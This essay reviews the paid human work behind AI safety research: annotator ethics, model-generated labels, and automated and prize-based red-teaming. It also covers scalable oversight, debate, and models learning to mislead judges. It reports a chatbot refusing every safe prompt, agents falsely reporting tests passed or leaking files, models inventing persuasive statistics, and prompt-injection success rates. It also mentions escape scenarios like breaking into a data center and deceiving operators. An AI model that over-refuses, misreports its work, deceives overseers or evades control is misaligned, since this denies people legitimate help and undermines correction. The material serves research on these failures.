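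Institutional review boards (IRBs) disagree about what counts as research on human subjects. Whittier College's board says that interviews about things, products or policies may not count, while Loyola University's guidance covers any project that interacts with people and publishes the data.

Three cases show where the line falls.

Kaushik and colleagues would class a labeler who applies a written rule, such as Redwood's definition of injury, as staff, because her answers matter only as information about the stories. Loyola's guidance would class her as a human subject if the team published the labels.

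If the same labeler also fills in a well-being survey, she gives researchers information about herself. When they publish the results, as Ganguli and colleagues did, she is a research subject for that part of the project, even if she is staff for the rest. An anonymous survey could well qualify for an exemption from full review, but Kaushik and colleagues stress that an IRB, not the researchers, has to confirm the exemption.

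A person whose performance is being measured is clearly a research subject. In one experiment that Kaushik and colleagues describe, researchers paid crowdworkers 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage. They paid a second group an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The researchers then compared the questions to learn how the setup changed what people wrote.

In Anthropic's red-teaming project, reviewers labeled conversations and answered a well-being survey, and the researchers estimated how effective each attack writer was. A university team doing the same work would have had to consult its institutional review board (IRB), whereas Anthropic's ethics review was internal and informal.

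Whether annotators count as human subjects is harder to decide for harm labels than for Kaushik and colleagues' main examples, such as marking parts of speech. When a team leaves "harmful" undefined, each label records what one person considers harmful. That is arguably information about the annotator, especially if the team compares how men and women answered, as Google's researchers did with the DICES data. The answer therefore depends partly on the guidelines and partly on the planned analysis. A team that wants to study disagreement among annotators should ask its IRB before it collects the labels.

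Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole. If one team publishes labels with anonymous worker IDs and another team analyzes the workers, it is possible that neither project needs review, although a single team that did both would need it. In one case, researchers used published datasets to train models that predicted which crowdworker had written a text. Analyzing workers is more sensitive with red-teaming data, because outsiders could study how readily particular workers produce offensive language. Kaushik and colleagues propose extending the rule to researchers who release such data as well as those who analyze it. They add that one team could use the same loophole by splitting its project in two, so boards may need to consider related studies together.

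The Common Rule binds only institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. Much of the research that AI companies fund themselves is therefore probably outside the rule, however distressing the work is. Some companies set up their own review boards. The one at TaskUs, chaired by an outside researcher, exempted the study of the company's moderators because the researchers were analyzing survey data from which they had removed people's identities. But Savio and colleagues had run those surveys themselves for research, so the board's reasoning comes close to the loophole that Kaushik and colleagues describe, although the moderators gave written consent.

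Even a strict IRB can require a clear warning and the right to stop, but it has little control over a vendor's wages or health insurance. Kaushik and colleagues say that labor and workplace safety law should protect annotators who aren't research subjects. That works for employees, but open platforms and many vendors treat their workers as independent contractors, and much of that law doesn't cover contractors. Someone who writes threats for a private laboratory through such a vendor may have neither IRB review nor the protection of those laws.

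Voluntary guidance can fill part of this gap. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include several large AI developers, publishes guidelines for companies that buy annotation work. It asks these companies to pay above the local living wage, run a pilot, give workers tested instructions and set up a regular way for workers to raise problems. These steps would have addressed several of the complaints from Kenya and the United States. But companies can ignore the guidelines without penalty, so workers can rely on them only if the company buying the work writes them into its contract with the vendor.

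## Models and specialists in place of the crowd

A team can use a language model to spare people some harmful reading and writing. It can also replace crowdworkers with experts, or with members of the public who compete for prizes. Each substitute takes over a different part of the work.

| Substitute | What it replaces | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written labels | Choosing between answers and marking them harmful | Writing the rules, labeling a small test set, auditing |
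| Model-written attacks | Typing large numbers of attacks | Choosing which harms to test, checking that successes are real |
| Domain experts | Attacks and judgments that need special training | Writing instructions, deciding which findings break the policy |
| Open competitions | Recruiting attackers and paying them for their time | Designing the targets, settling disputes about who succeeded |

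### Labels from written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues trained a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which complied with many harmful requests.

In the first stage, this model answered a prompt meant to provoke harm. The researchers told it to criticize its own answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and then to rewrite the answer. They repeated this until each prompt had four rewrites, then trained a new model to imitate the rewrites. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm.

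The second stage followed ordinary RLHF, except that a language model replaced people in labeling harmlessness. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another language model picked the less harmful one according to one of the principles. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer, which worked much better than recording only its choice. They trained a preference model on 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

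People still did a lot of the work. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts and supplied all the helpfulness comparisons. The researchers wrote the principles, which they called ad hoc, and workers from Surge AI made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models.

Those workers judged the new models significantly more harmless than models trained on human harm labels, and only slightly less helpful. But the comparison favored the new method, because the human harm labels were collected before workers were told to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones. New human labels collected under that instruction might have narrowed the gap.

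Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared the two sources of labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained one chatbot on human comparisons of answers and another on comparisons by PaLM 2, a Google language model. PaLM 2 read the instructions, the conversation and the two answers, and the researchers took the probability it gave to each choice. Because models can favor an answer for its position, the researchers asked twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results.

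Human evaluators then preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the RLHF model's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. The difference between the RLAIF and RLHF models was not statistically significant in either task. Evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that PaLM 2's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

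The harmlessness result is less impressive than it looks. The human labels came from HH-RLHF, where Chehbouni and colleagues found flawed replies, and a model trained on those replies was easy to beat. The evaluators also marked each answer only as harmless or harmful, so a bare refusal presumably did as well as a careful explanation. PaLM 2's best harmlessness labels matched the dataset's 72% of the time, but the dataset's labels are so noisy that many of the mismatches may not have been PaLM 2's mistakes.

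### What went wrong with OpenAI's safety labels

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) started with better human labels. OpenAI's annotators had detailed guidelines and months of experience labeling similar prompts. For each prompt, they collected four answers, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer.

The first chatbot trained on these labels refused every safe prompt in the test set. The researchers had asked annotators to collect varied answers, but had not said how often the answers to a safe prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had a low-rated refusal. The data therefore held three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and the preference model scored a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer. The safety labels caused the chatbot to refuse safe prompts even though they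 made up only 1% of the preference data. The researchers replaced one answer to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 and trained again.

In one experiment, when users were thinking about self-harm, some annotators favored answers that gave an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. The team also had to audit a sample of labels every week and keep explaining what it meant by "diverse" answers.

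Mu and colleagues then replaced the human safety labels with a model that answers narrow yes-or-no questions. Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers write a policy that says which requests the chatbot should refuse, and how.
2. They break the policy into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user".
3. A language model, the grader, reads each answer and gives the probability that each statement is true.
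4. A small program learns how much each statement should raise or lower the answer's score.

The total score is

R_total = R_pm + w_1 φ_1 + w_2 φ_2 + …

where R_pm is the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness, φ_i is mostly the grader's probability for statement i, and w_i is its weight. To learn the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt, from ideal to unacceptable. For each pair of answers, the program tries to reduce max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better), which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point.

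Suppose someone asks how to break into a car, and the preference model scores a refusal that lectures the user at 2.0 and a polite refusal, the better response, at 1.8. A grader then estimates the probability that the statement "criticizes the user" is true of each response, giving 90% for the lecture and 10% for the polite refusal. If the statement has a weight of −1.5, multiplying each probability by that weight and adding the result to the original score gives 0.65 for the lecture and 1.65 for the polite refusal, which now ranks higher.

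Researchers on the team compared the finished chatbots without knowing which was which. An automated moderation model also checked the answers to 790 unsafe prompts taken from real conversations.

| Training data | No disallowed content (researchers' review) | Safe prompts answered (researchers' review) | No disallowed content (790 real prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 73.7% |
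| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.9% |

Mu and colleagues summarize the researchers' review with an F1 score, which gives equal weight to avoiding disallowed content and to answering safe prompts. The chatbot trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1 and the one trained on human labels scored 91.7. But the chatbot with no safety training scored 95.8, even though it produced disallowed content for about a quarter of the real unsafe prompts. The score is a poor guide for anyone more worried about dangerous answers than needless refusals. On the real prompts, the chatbot with rule-based rewards produced disallowed content 4.1% of the time, against 1.0% for the one trained on human labels. Human labels might therefore be the better choice for a chatbot that gets questions about weapons, even if rules might be better for a homework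 helper.

The new method needed far less human labeling. Researchers labeled 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader got 94% of the statements right, but the next largest only 75%, so the method depends on a strong model. The method is also easier to correct, because a team can rewrite a rule and rescore every answer, whereas a change in human guidelines may mean collecting the labels again. Mu and colleagues expect the method to work less well for qualities that are hard to put into rules, such as what makes a good essay.

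The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers went on to use the tools that produced cheap preference labels for grading models and scoring answers against written rubrics as well. But Anthropic and other developers still pay people for comparisons.

### Whether models label as reliably as people

Nakamura and colleagues had models, crowdworkers and three PhD students (themselves) apply the same rules to political science texts, and also compared how reliable each group was. On the seven tasks with clearer rules or texts, the students agreed with each other at an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with the students at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the seven harder tasks, the students' agreement with each other fell to 0.28, and the models' agreement with the students fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. On both groups of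 tasks, the crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did.

This is good evidence that a recent model can follow a written rule about as consistently as an attentive person, and more consistently than someone hired for a single short task. It is weaker evidence for preferring models to trained annotators. Each crowdworker labeled only 20 texts, half of them chosen because the models disagreed on them, and the students had no training or practice on the tasks either. The researchers say their results don't show how models compare with trained expert coders.

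GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped to draft the rules, which may have made them easier for models to follow, though the main findings also held for three papers with more detailed original rules. None of the 14 tasks involved judging whether an answer was harmful, so a model that matches a student at recognizing a speech about taxes may still be worse at recognizing a veiled threat.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, having people review a model's labels didn't save time. They took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People also tend to adopt the suggestions, so their time is better spent labeling a random sample without seeing the model's answers or secretly consulting a chatbot. The team can then compare their labels with the model's.

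A small set of careful human labels can also correct a large set from a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with the book, describes new work that combines the two and proves under what conditions the combination recovers people's real preferences. In 2023, Lee and colleagues found that mixing both kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone, but they thought other ways of combining them might work.

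### Attacks written by models

In automated red-teaming, a program sends a model many attacks and checks the answers for failures. Often another language model writes the attacks. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared automated and manual attacks in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. Their company, Dreadnode, runs a website where people try to make protected language models reveal a secret or break a rule. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 such challenges.

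Users who automated some or all of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But people chose their own method, and anyone able to write a program for this is probably a more skilled attacker to begin with. On the other hand, people may turn to automation only after failing by hand, which would make automation look less effective than it is. The researchers also had to infer who was using a program from the timing and content of the messages.

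The number of attempts could explain much of the gap. Only about 2% of all attempts worked. If every attempt had a 2% chance, someone who made 18 attempts, the median for a user, would succeed 30% of the time, and a program that made 100 would succeed 87% of the time. Automation did best on challenges that required systematic search, while people sometimes did better on those that needed a creative idea. When people succeeded by hand, they were often about five times faster.

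OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges that automated methods often repeated known attack strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. OpenAI researchers trained a model to write attacks and rewarded it both for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts. The second reward is similar to paying contractors extra for attacks unlike those already collected. OpenAI reports that this method produced much more varied attacks that still worked.

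*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested whether a program needs ideas from people. The program's success rate was 75% with only techniques that people had developed, 78% with only techniques it had proposed itself, and 82% or 86% with both (the paper gives both figures). The program can evidently find techniques that work, but the test compared two libraries for the same program, so it is weak evidence of what skilled people would have found in the same time.

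Automation is cheaper mainly because it saves skilled people's time. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual work as slow and demanding, and favors using machines for scale while people direct the strategy. The saving is smaller if people still judge the results. In DeepMind's STAR project, workers spent as many hours judging conversations as holding them, so automating only the attacks would have cut the paid time by about half.

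*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation could leave people fewer chances to develop red-teaming skills. It also points out that the field has no standard definition of success, so any claim that machines are better depends on how success is counted. The lack of a standard definition is just as much a problem for exercises run by people.

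### Experts, the public and prize money

OpenAI brings in outside experts before it releases major models. It chooses them based on which dangers it considers most likely, given what the model can do and what went wrong with earlier models. The group may include scientists, cybersecurity specialists, people who know a region's politics and speakers of particular languages. OpenAI's staff set the initial priorities, and the outside experts refine or expand them.

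The company then chooses which version of the model the experts will test. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal new dangers, but it can't show whether the planned safeguards work. The experts get instructions, an interface and a format for recording their findings. Afterwards, staff decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, and turn the useful examples into automated tests for later models. OpenAI used this process for its o1 models in 2024, testing areas that included real-world attack planning and the natural sciences.

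Experts can recognize dangerous answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers could not have told from useless ones. But *Beyond Majority Vote* paid its medical experts $130 an hour, six and a half times the rate of Anthropic's $20-an-hour reviewers, so it makes sense to send experts only the answers that need them.

Public exercises bring in a wider range of people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a late-2024 pilot open to all US residents, in which 457 people enrolled to test three language models. It also covers a challenge in Singapore that looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Workers from a single country would struggle to find such bias.

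Competitions attract skilled attackers with prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran in March and April 2025 with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents, meaning the models could use tools such as a simulated shop or a file of medical records. The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a rule that the attackers tried to make the agent break. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded.

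The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success. Redwood's contractors needed 26 minutes for each attack on its final classifier, so they would have had to earn less than $7 an hour to match that price. But the targets were different, and the price was low partly because the prizes averaged only $86 per participant and many people presumably won nothing.

Every model repeatedly broke every kind of rule. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and instructions hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1%. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 could not have found the weakness to hidden instructions, because their chatbot had no tools and read only their messages. A crowd given the same agents might have found it too, so some of the credit belongs to the people who designed the targets. More capable models were not consistently harder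 to break, though these were models from early 2025.

The organizers paid prizes for being first and for the number and speed of successes, and many attacks reused a template. They kept 4,700 of the best attacks as a test for other models, with at most five for each pairing of a model and a scenario. A model judged the attempts first, and participants could appeal its decisions to human experts. Participants had reason to appeal when the model wrongly rejected an attack but not when it wrongly accepted one, so appeals probably corrected only the wrongful rejections.

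### Mistakes that the judge and the chatbot share

The main objection to model-written labels is that the judge may have the same blind spots as the chatbot. If both learned from web pages that give a wrong drug dose, the chatbot may repeat the dose and the judge may approve it. The competition gives some support for this worry, because attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially models from the same company, which suggests that models share weaknesses. Judges are language models too, so they may share these weaknesses, but this evidence is about how models are fooled rather than how they judge.

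Training against the judge makes the problem worse. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers in a test, and the judge recognizes 90 of them. Training on the judge's scores could remove those 90 and leave the other 10. A second test with the same judge would then find no harmful answers. Mu and colleagues used the same grader statements in training and in their automated tests. They acknowledge this risk, so they added human reviews and other tools.

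One reply is that a model can recognize a fault that it would still commit. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge and the starting chatbot were the same model, and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time. However, that experiment measured helpfulness, so it doesn't show that a model can find its own dangerous answers. Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

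People share mistakes too. Anthropic's workers trusted dead links, and some of OpenAI's recommended a hotline that many users couldn't call. This supports using both people and models, because they are less likely to miss the same things than two copies of one model are. Using model judges from several developers helps for the same reason, though perhaps not much if they all learned from similar text.

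The most convincing reply is that a team can measure the judge's mistakes. If the judge and the chatbot share a blind spot that affects 1% of answers, a random sample of 518 answers will almost certainly include at least one case. If it affects one answer in 1,000, the chance falls to about 40%. Mu and colleagues' 518 answers were not a random sample, because a model wrote the conversations to cover their rules, and a model may not write conversations that expose failures it can't detect. A team would do better to have people label a random sample of real conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. This would catch mistakes a careful person would notice, but not those in answers that nobody on the team can assess.

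## Safety questions paid non-experts can and cannot answer

Whether a team can rest a safety result on outsiders' work depends on the failure it is looking for. Five conditions matter.

1. The worker can recognize the failure. Nearly any adult can tell that a chatbot has insulted someone, but few can tell whether its recipe for methamphetamine would work. Ganguli and colleagues also asked their attackers how harmful and how usable each reply was. They left both questions out of their results because the answers showed no clear pattern.
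2. The failure shows in what the worker sees. An insult is on the screen. But if a coding agent reports that its program passed tests it never ran, a worker who reads only the report will approve it.
3. Someone can write the definition down. Redwood's definition of injury was clear enough that two labelers rarely disagreed about ordinary snippets. "Manipulation" is harder to define. A chatbot that mentions an expiring discount three times may be pressuring the user or reminding her, and a rule against repetition would also forbid reminders to take medicine.
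4. The workers make errors much less often than the failure occurs. If a chatbot breaks a rule in 8% of conversations and workers wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones, the measured rate will be roughly right. If it fails three times in 100,000, the false flags will far outnumber the failures.
5. The team may show the material to outsiders. Contractors can read violent fan fiction at home. A team can't send secret test questions or instructions for growing a pathogen to a vendor's whole pool, especially after the theft at Mercor.

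A result needs all five.

### Five kinds of work

| Work | Main obstacle | What paid non-experts can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Finding offensive or plainly dangerous replies | Very rare failures | Attacks and labels |
| Judging the style of refusals | People recognize a preachy refusal more easily than they define one | Preferences, reported as the opinions of a particular group |
| Judging technical answers in chemistry or security | Most people can't tell a working answer from a useless one, and a working one may be too dangerous to pass around | Attempts to get past a refusal, and labels for whether the model refused |
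| Reading long records of an agent's actions | One bad step among hundreds, or a step missing from the record | Answers to narrow questions about selected passages |
| Detecting deception by a model that knows more than its judge | The model can make a wrong answer look right | Evidence about how people are fooled |

Non-experts can tell whether a chatbot refused to explain how to make a nerve agent, but if it didn't refuse, an expert has to decide whether the explanation was dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues suggested letting workers mark attacks that need expert judgment. This would take little effort and probably catch the obvious cases, but it would miss those where a worker wrongly thinks she can judge the answer herself, such as when a chatbot gives cleaning advice that would release chlorine gas.

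Agent records are also difficult because they can be long. An agent might take 400 actions overnight and copy a customer file to a public folder in one of them. Any adult who read that line would understand the problem, but a worker with five minutes may not reach it.

### Judges who know less than the model

Scalable oversight means supervising a system that may outperform its supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried out a way to study it called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the result at the end.

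The experiment was a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Surge AI supplied ten people, paid at least $20 an hour, with five working on each of two tasks. One task had 100 multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialized subjects. The other had 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had up to five minutes per question, though the stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The model was a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic chatbot.

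| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People did better with the model's help than they did alone, and better than the model did alone. The timed reading task is also the closest evidence here on judging long agent records, because in both cases the failure is somewhere in a text that the judge doesn't have time to finish.

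Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each of two groups of five because those two people had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. This fits the design, but it makes it harder to see cases where the model's help doesn't improve people's answers. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not have. On 84 of the exam questions, the group's weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, but about 16 of those answers were wrong.

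The participants may not have been overseeing the model at all. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model on an exam question were less likely to get it right. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from participants answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise using the model's answer.

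By a rough calculation, that strategy alone could explain the assisted participants' score of 75%. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as these participants did alone. If he instead defers to a model that is right 57% of the time whenever he doesn't know, he will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. The participants' notes show that they did cross-examine the model, for example by asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation in between, so they may well have caught some errors. But they could have reached that score without catching any. The strategy also stops helping once the model can answer every question its judges can.

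Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help less. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's first answer was right on exactly three of the four.

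The participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its first answer. They correctly overruled that answer in 72 of the 192 cases where it was wrong, though in 20 of those 72 the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The overall score implies that they also ended up wrong in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where the first answer was right, which is more than the 72 they gained.

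Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better when its first answer was wrong, but their overall score of 73% was not significantly higher than the other group's 69%. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference. In a second study, people who could check answers online became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

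Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people can supervise models more capable than themselves. (The review found no clear overall effect in either direction among its experiments from 2022 and 2023.)

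### Training a model on fallible judgments

Developers also train models on people's judgments, so a model could learn to exploit the judges' mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training teaches models to do this.

On questions about long stories, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These workers could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. On programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

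The researchers compared judgments of the models before and after RLHF. For the stories, they tried two preference models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

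| | Stories, reward from judged arguments | Stories, reward from public votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers people approved | 6 points | 9 points | 14 points |
| Share of judgments that were wrong | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |
| Share of wrong answers that people approved | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | 30% → 48% |

The models were barely more accurate after training. When answering questions about the stories, the trained models invented convincing statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs but still made more mistakes.

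Safety comparisons that count the faults reviewers find in each version of a model are common, but they can be misleading because reviewers' error rate depends on the model they are judging. Suppose two versions each write 100 faulty programs, and reviewers approve 30 from the first and 48 from the second. The number of faulty programs they catch falls from 70 to 52, although the model is no better. Using the same reviewers for both versions doesn't solve this.

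But the story results are much weaker than they first looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories to 482 tokens (words or word fragments), when the average story has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The preference models did not receive the story, so training could reward an argument only for sounding right.

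Chandna and colleagues reran the setup that used public votes, with a newer model, the full story and a step-by-step reasoning prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model's reward no longer rose while its accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or test the other story setup. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, but the researchers said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

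Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, arguing that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that withholding the story imitates supervisors who have no time to read it. That fairly describes some supervisors, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention the missing text. The critics accept that training on human approval gives a model some incentive to mislead people.

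The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but it is better evidence of how well people spot wrong answers. Even before RLHF, experienced readers with the story in front of them approved more than 40% of the wrong answers they saw. Neither the missing text nor the reply to it changes that result.

### Hearing both sides

In a method called debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. This might help the judge, because each copy can point out the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which they choose so that it is right half the time.

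In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people recruited through Prolific judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three short turns.

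Judges who read a debate went from 41% correct to 58%, while judges with a single adviser went from 51% to 49%. The debate percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 of 92 judges answering correctly. With so few judges, 58% is not clearly better than chance, although the improvement was statistically significant. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

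Combining judges helped more. When the researchers grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not help. The most confident 28% of judgments were right 75% of the time. A team could accept those and send the rest to experts, though one in four of the accepted judgments would still be wrong.

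*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar advantage on claims about COVID-19, where people already had strong opinions. Overall, debate improved accuracy by 10% compared with a single adviser. It helped people with mainstream beliefs more than skeptics, whose accuracy rose by only 4.7%.

The scores in the paper by Carro and colleagues don't support its title, which suggests that people make better judges than weaker AI models. When not instructed to hold a false belief, GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%. Both ended far above the people. These models mostly knew the answers already, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would judge a system that knows more than they do. The human result is more relevant to that problem because the people didn't know the subject.

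Nobody trained the debaters to persuade these judges, so neither debate study shows whether the advantage would hold under the kind of pressure Wen and colleagues tried to measure. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 research that compared four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

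### When a novice is the right person

Paid non-experts are well suited to testing what a model helps people without expertise do. Language models already beat experts on some written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, but these results don't show that a beginner could ask the right questions, recognize a useful answer and carry it out in a lab. Experts can't stand in for beginners in such a test because they would know what to ask and would notice a bad instruction.

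Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial to test whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Some of the 153 participants could use a language model while they worked, and the others had only the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, and independent assessors decided who had succeeded. Earlier trials of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time.

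Of the novices with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups had 77 and 76 people, these rates correspond to four and five successes. The trial provides no evidence that the models helped novices finish the sequence, but with so few successes, the data are compatible with a model cutting the success rate by three-quarters or nearly tripling it. Comparing success on individual steps that more novices can complete would be more precise. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

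The assessors in this trial needed to be able to recognize a dangerous answer. The novices couldn't, but that didn't matter because they didn't judge anything. The team still had to decide what it could safely let the novices practice, since the skills are useful for both medicine and weapons.

A team can use crowdworkers to measure how often people accept a model's false claims, as long as it knows from another source which claims are false. Wen and colleagues, for example, needed people who could be fooled, because specialists with unlimited time would have told them little about ordinary reviewers.

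### Better tools or better questions

One fair objection is that these experiments mostly tested people under poor conditions, such as three minutes and no help, which researchers could improve. In the timed reading task, five minutes with a mediocre 2022 chatbot raised people's accuracy from 49% to 77%, and the combined votes of four of them came within eight points of the accuracy of experts with no time limit. Redwood's rewriting tool also made contractors much faster at finding attacks.

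Researchers can also break a hard judgment into easy ones. Few people could say whether a record of 400 actions is safe, but most could read one highlighted passage and answer "Did the agent open a file outside the folder it was given?" Workers who stay for months can learn a definition thoroughly, as OpenAI's summarization labelers did. On this view, what non-experts can judge depends on their tools and training, which research teams have only begun to improve.

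But splitting up the work can hide harm that comes from a combination of steps. An agent might read a password file to fix a login problem, then send an error log to an outside server. Each step can look acceptable alone, and the workers will notice the danger only if someone thinks to ask whether the log contained the password.

Skeptics say the main difficulty is that somebody has to choose the question and the definition before any worker can help. Their best example is Redwood Research's injury project, where the contractors followed the instructions but Redwood later decided that the task itself was partly at fault. Even a classifier "trying its best" could let an injury through simply because it didn't recognize it. A bigger model would have scored better, but that wouldn't have shown much about whether a capable system would avoid deliberately causing harm.

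Redwood Research wanted to study catastrophes that a model can cause only if it is skilled, such as breaking into the data center that runs it and feeding the operators false data. The snippet labels measured something else. No labeler could have pointed this out by labeling snippets, and 100 more labelers would only have made the measurement more precise.

Skeptics also argue that little of a team's work requires a large paid workforce. If a definition is clear enough for a stranger to apply, a program or a language model can often apply it at a much lower cost, and if it isn't, the stranger's labels won't measure what the researchers want to measure.

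This second argument goes too far, because a team that lets a model apply its rules still needs people to check the model's work. Workers also improve definitions by finding cases the researchers hadn't considered, such as whether a zombie counts as a living person. But the first argument is hard to answer. The tools in Bowman and colleagues' experiment helped because the researchers had picked questions with known answers, and breaking up an agent's record helps only if someone knows what to look for.

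Before hiring anyone, a team can test whether its written definition is ready for non-experts. Two researchers can label the same 50 items separately, using only the definition, and compare their labels. If they often disagree and can't agree on a sentence that would have prevented it, the definition isn't ready. If they agree because both know some chemistry, the team needs chemists to do the labeling.
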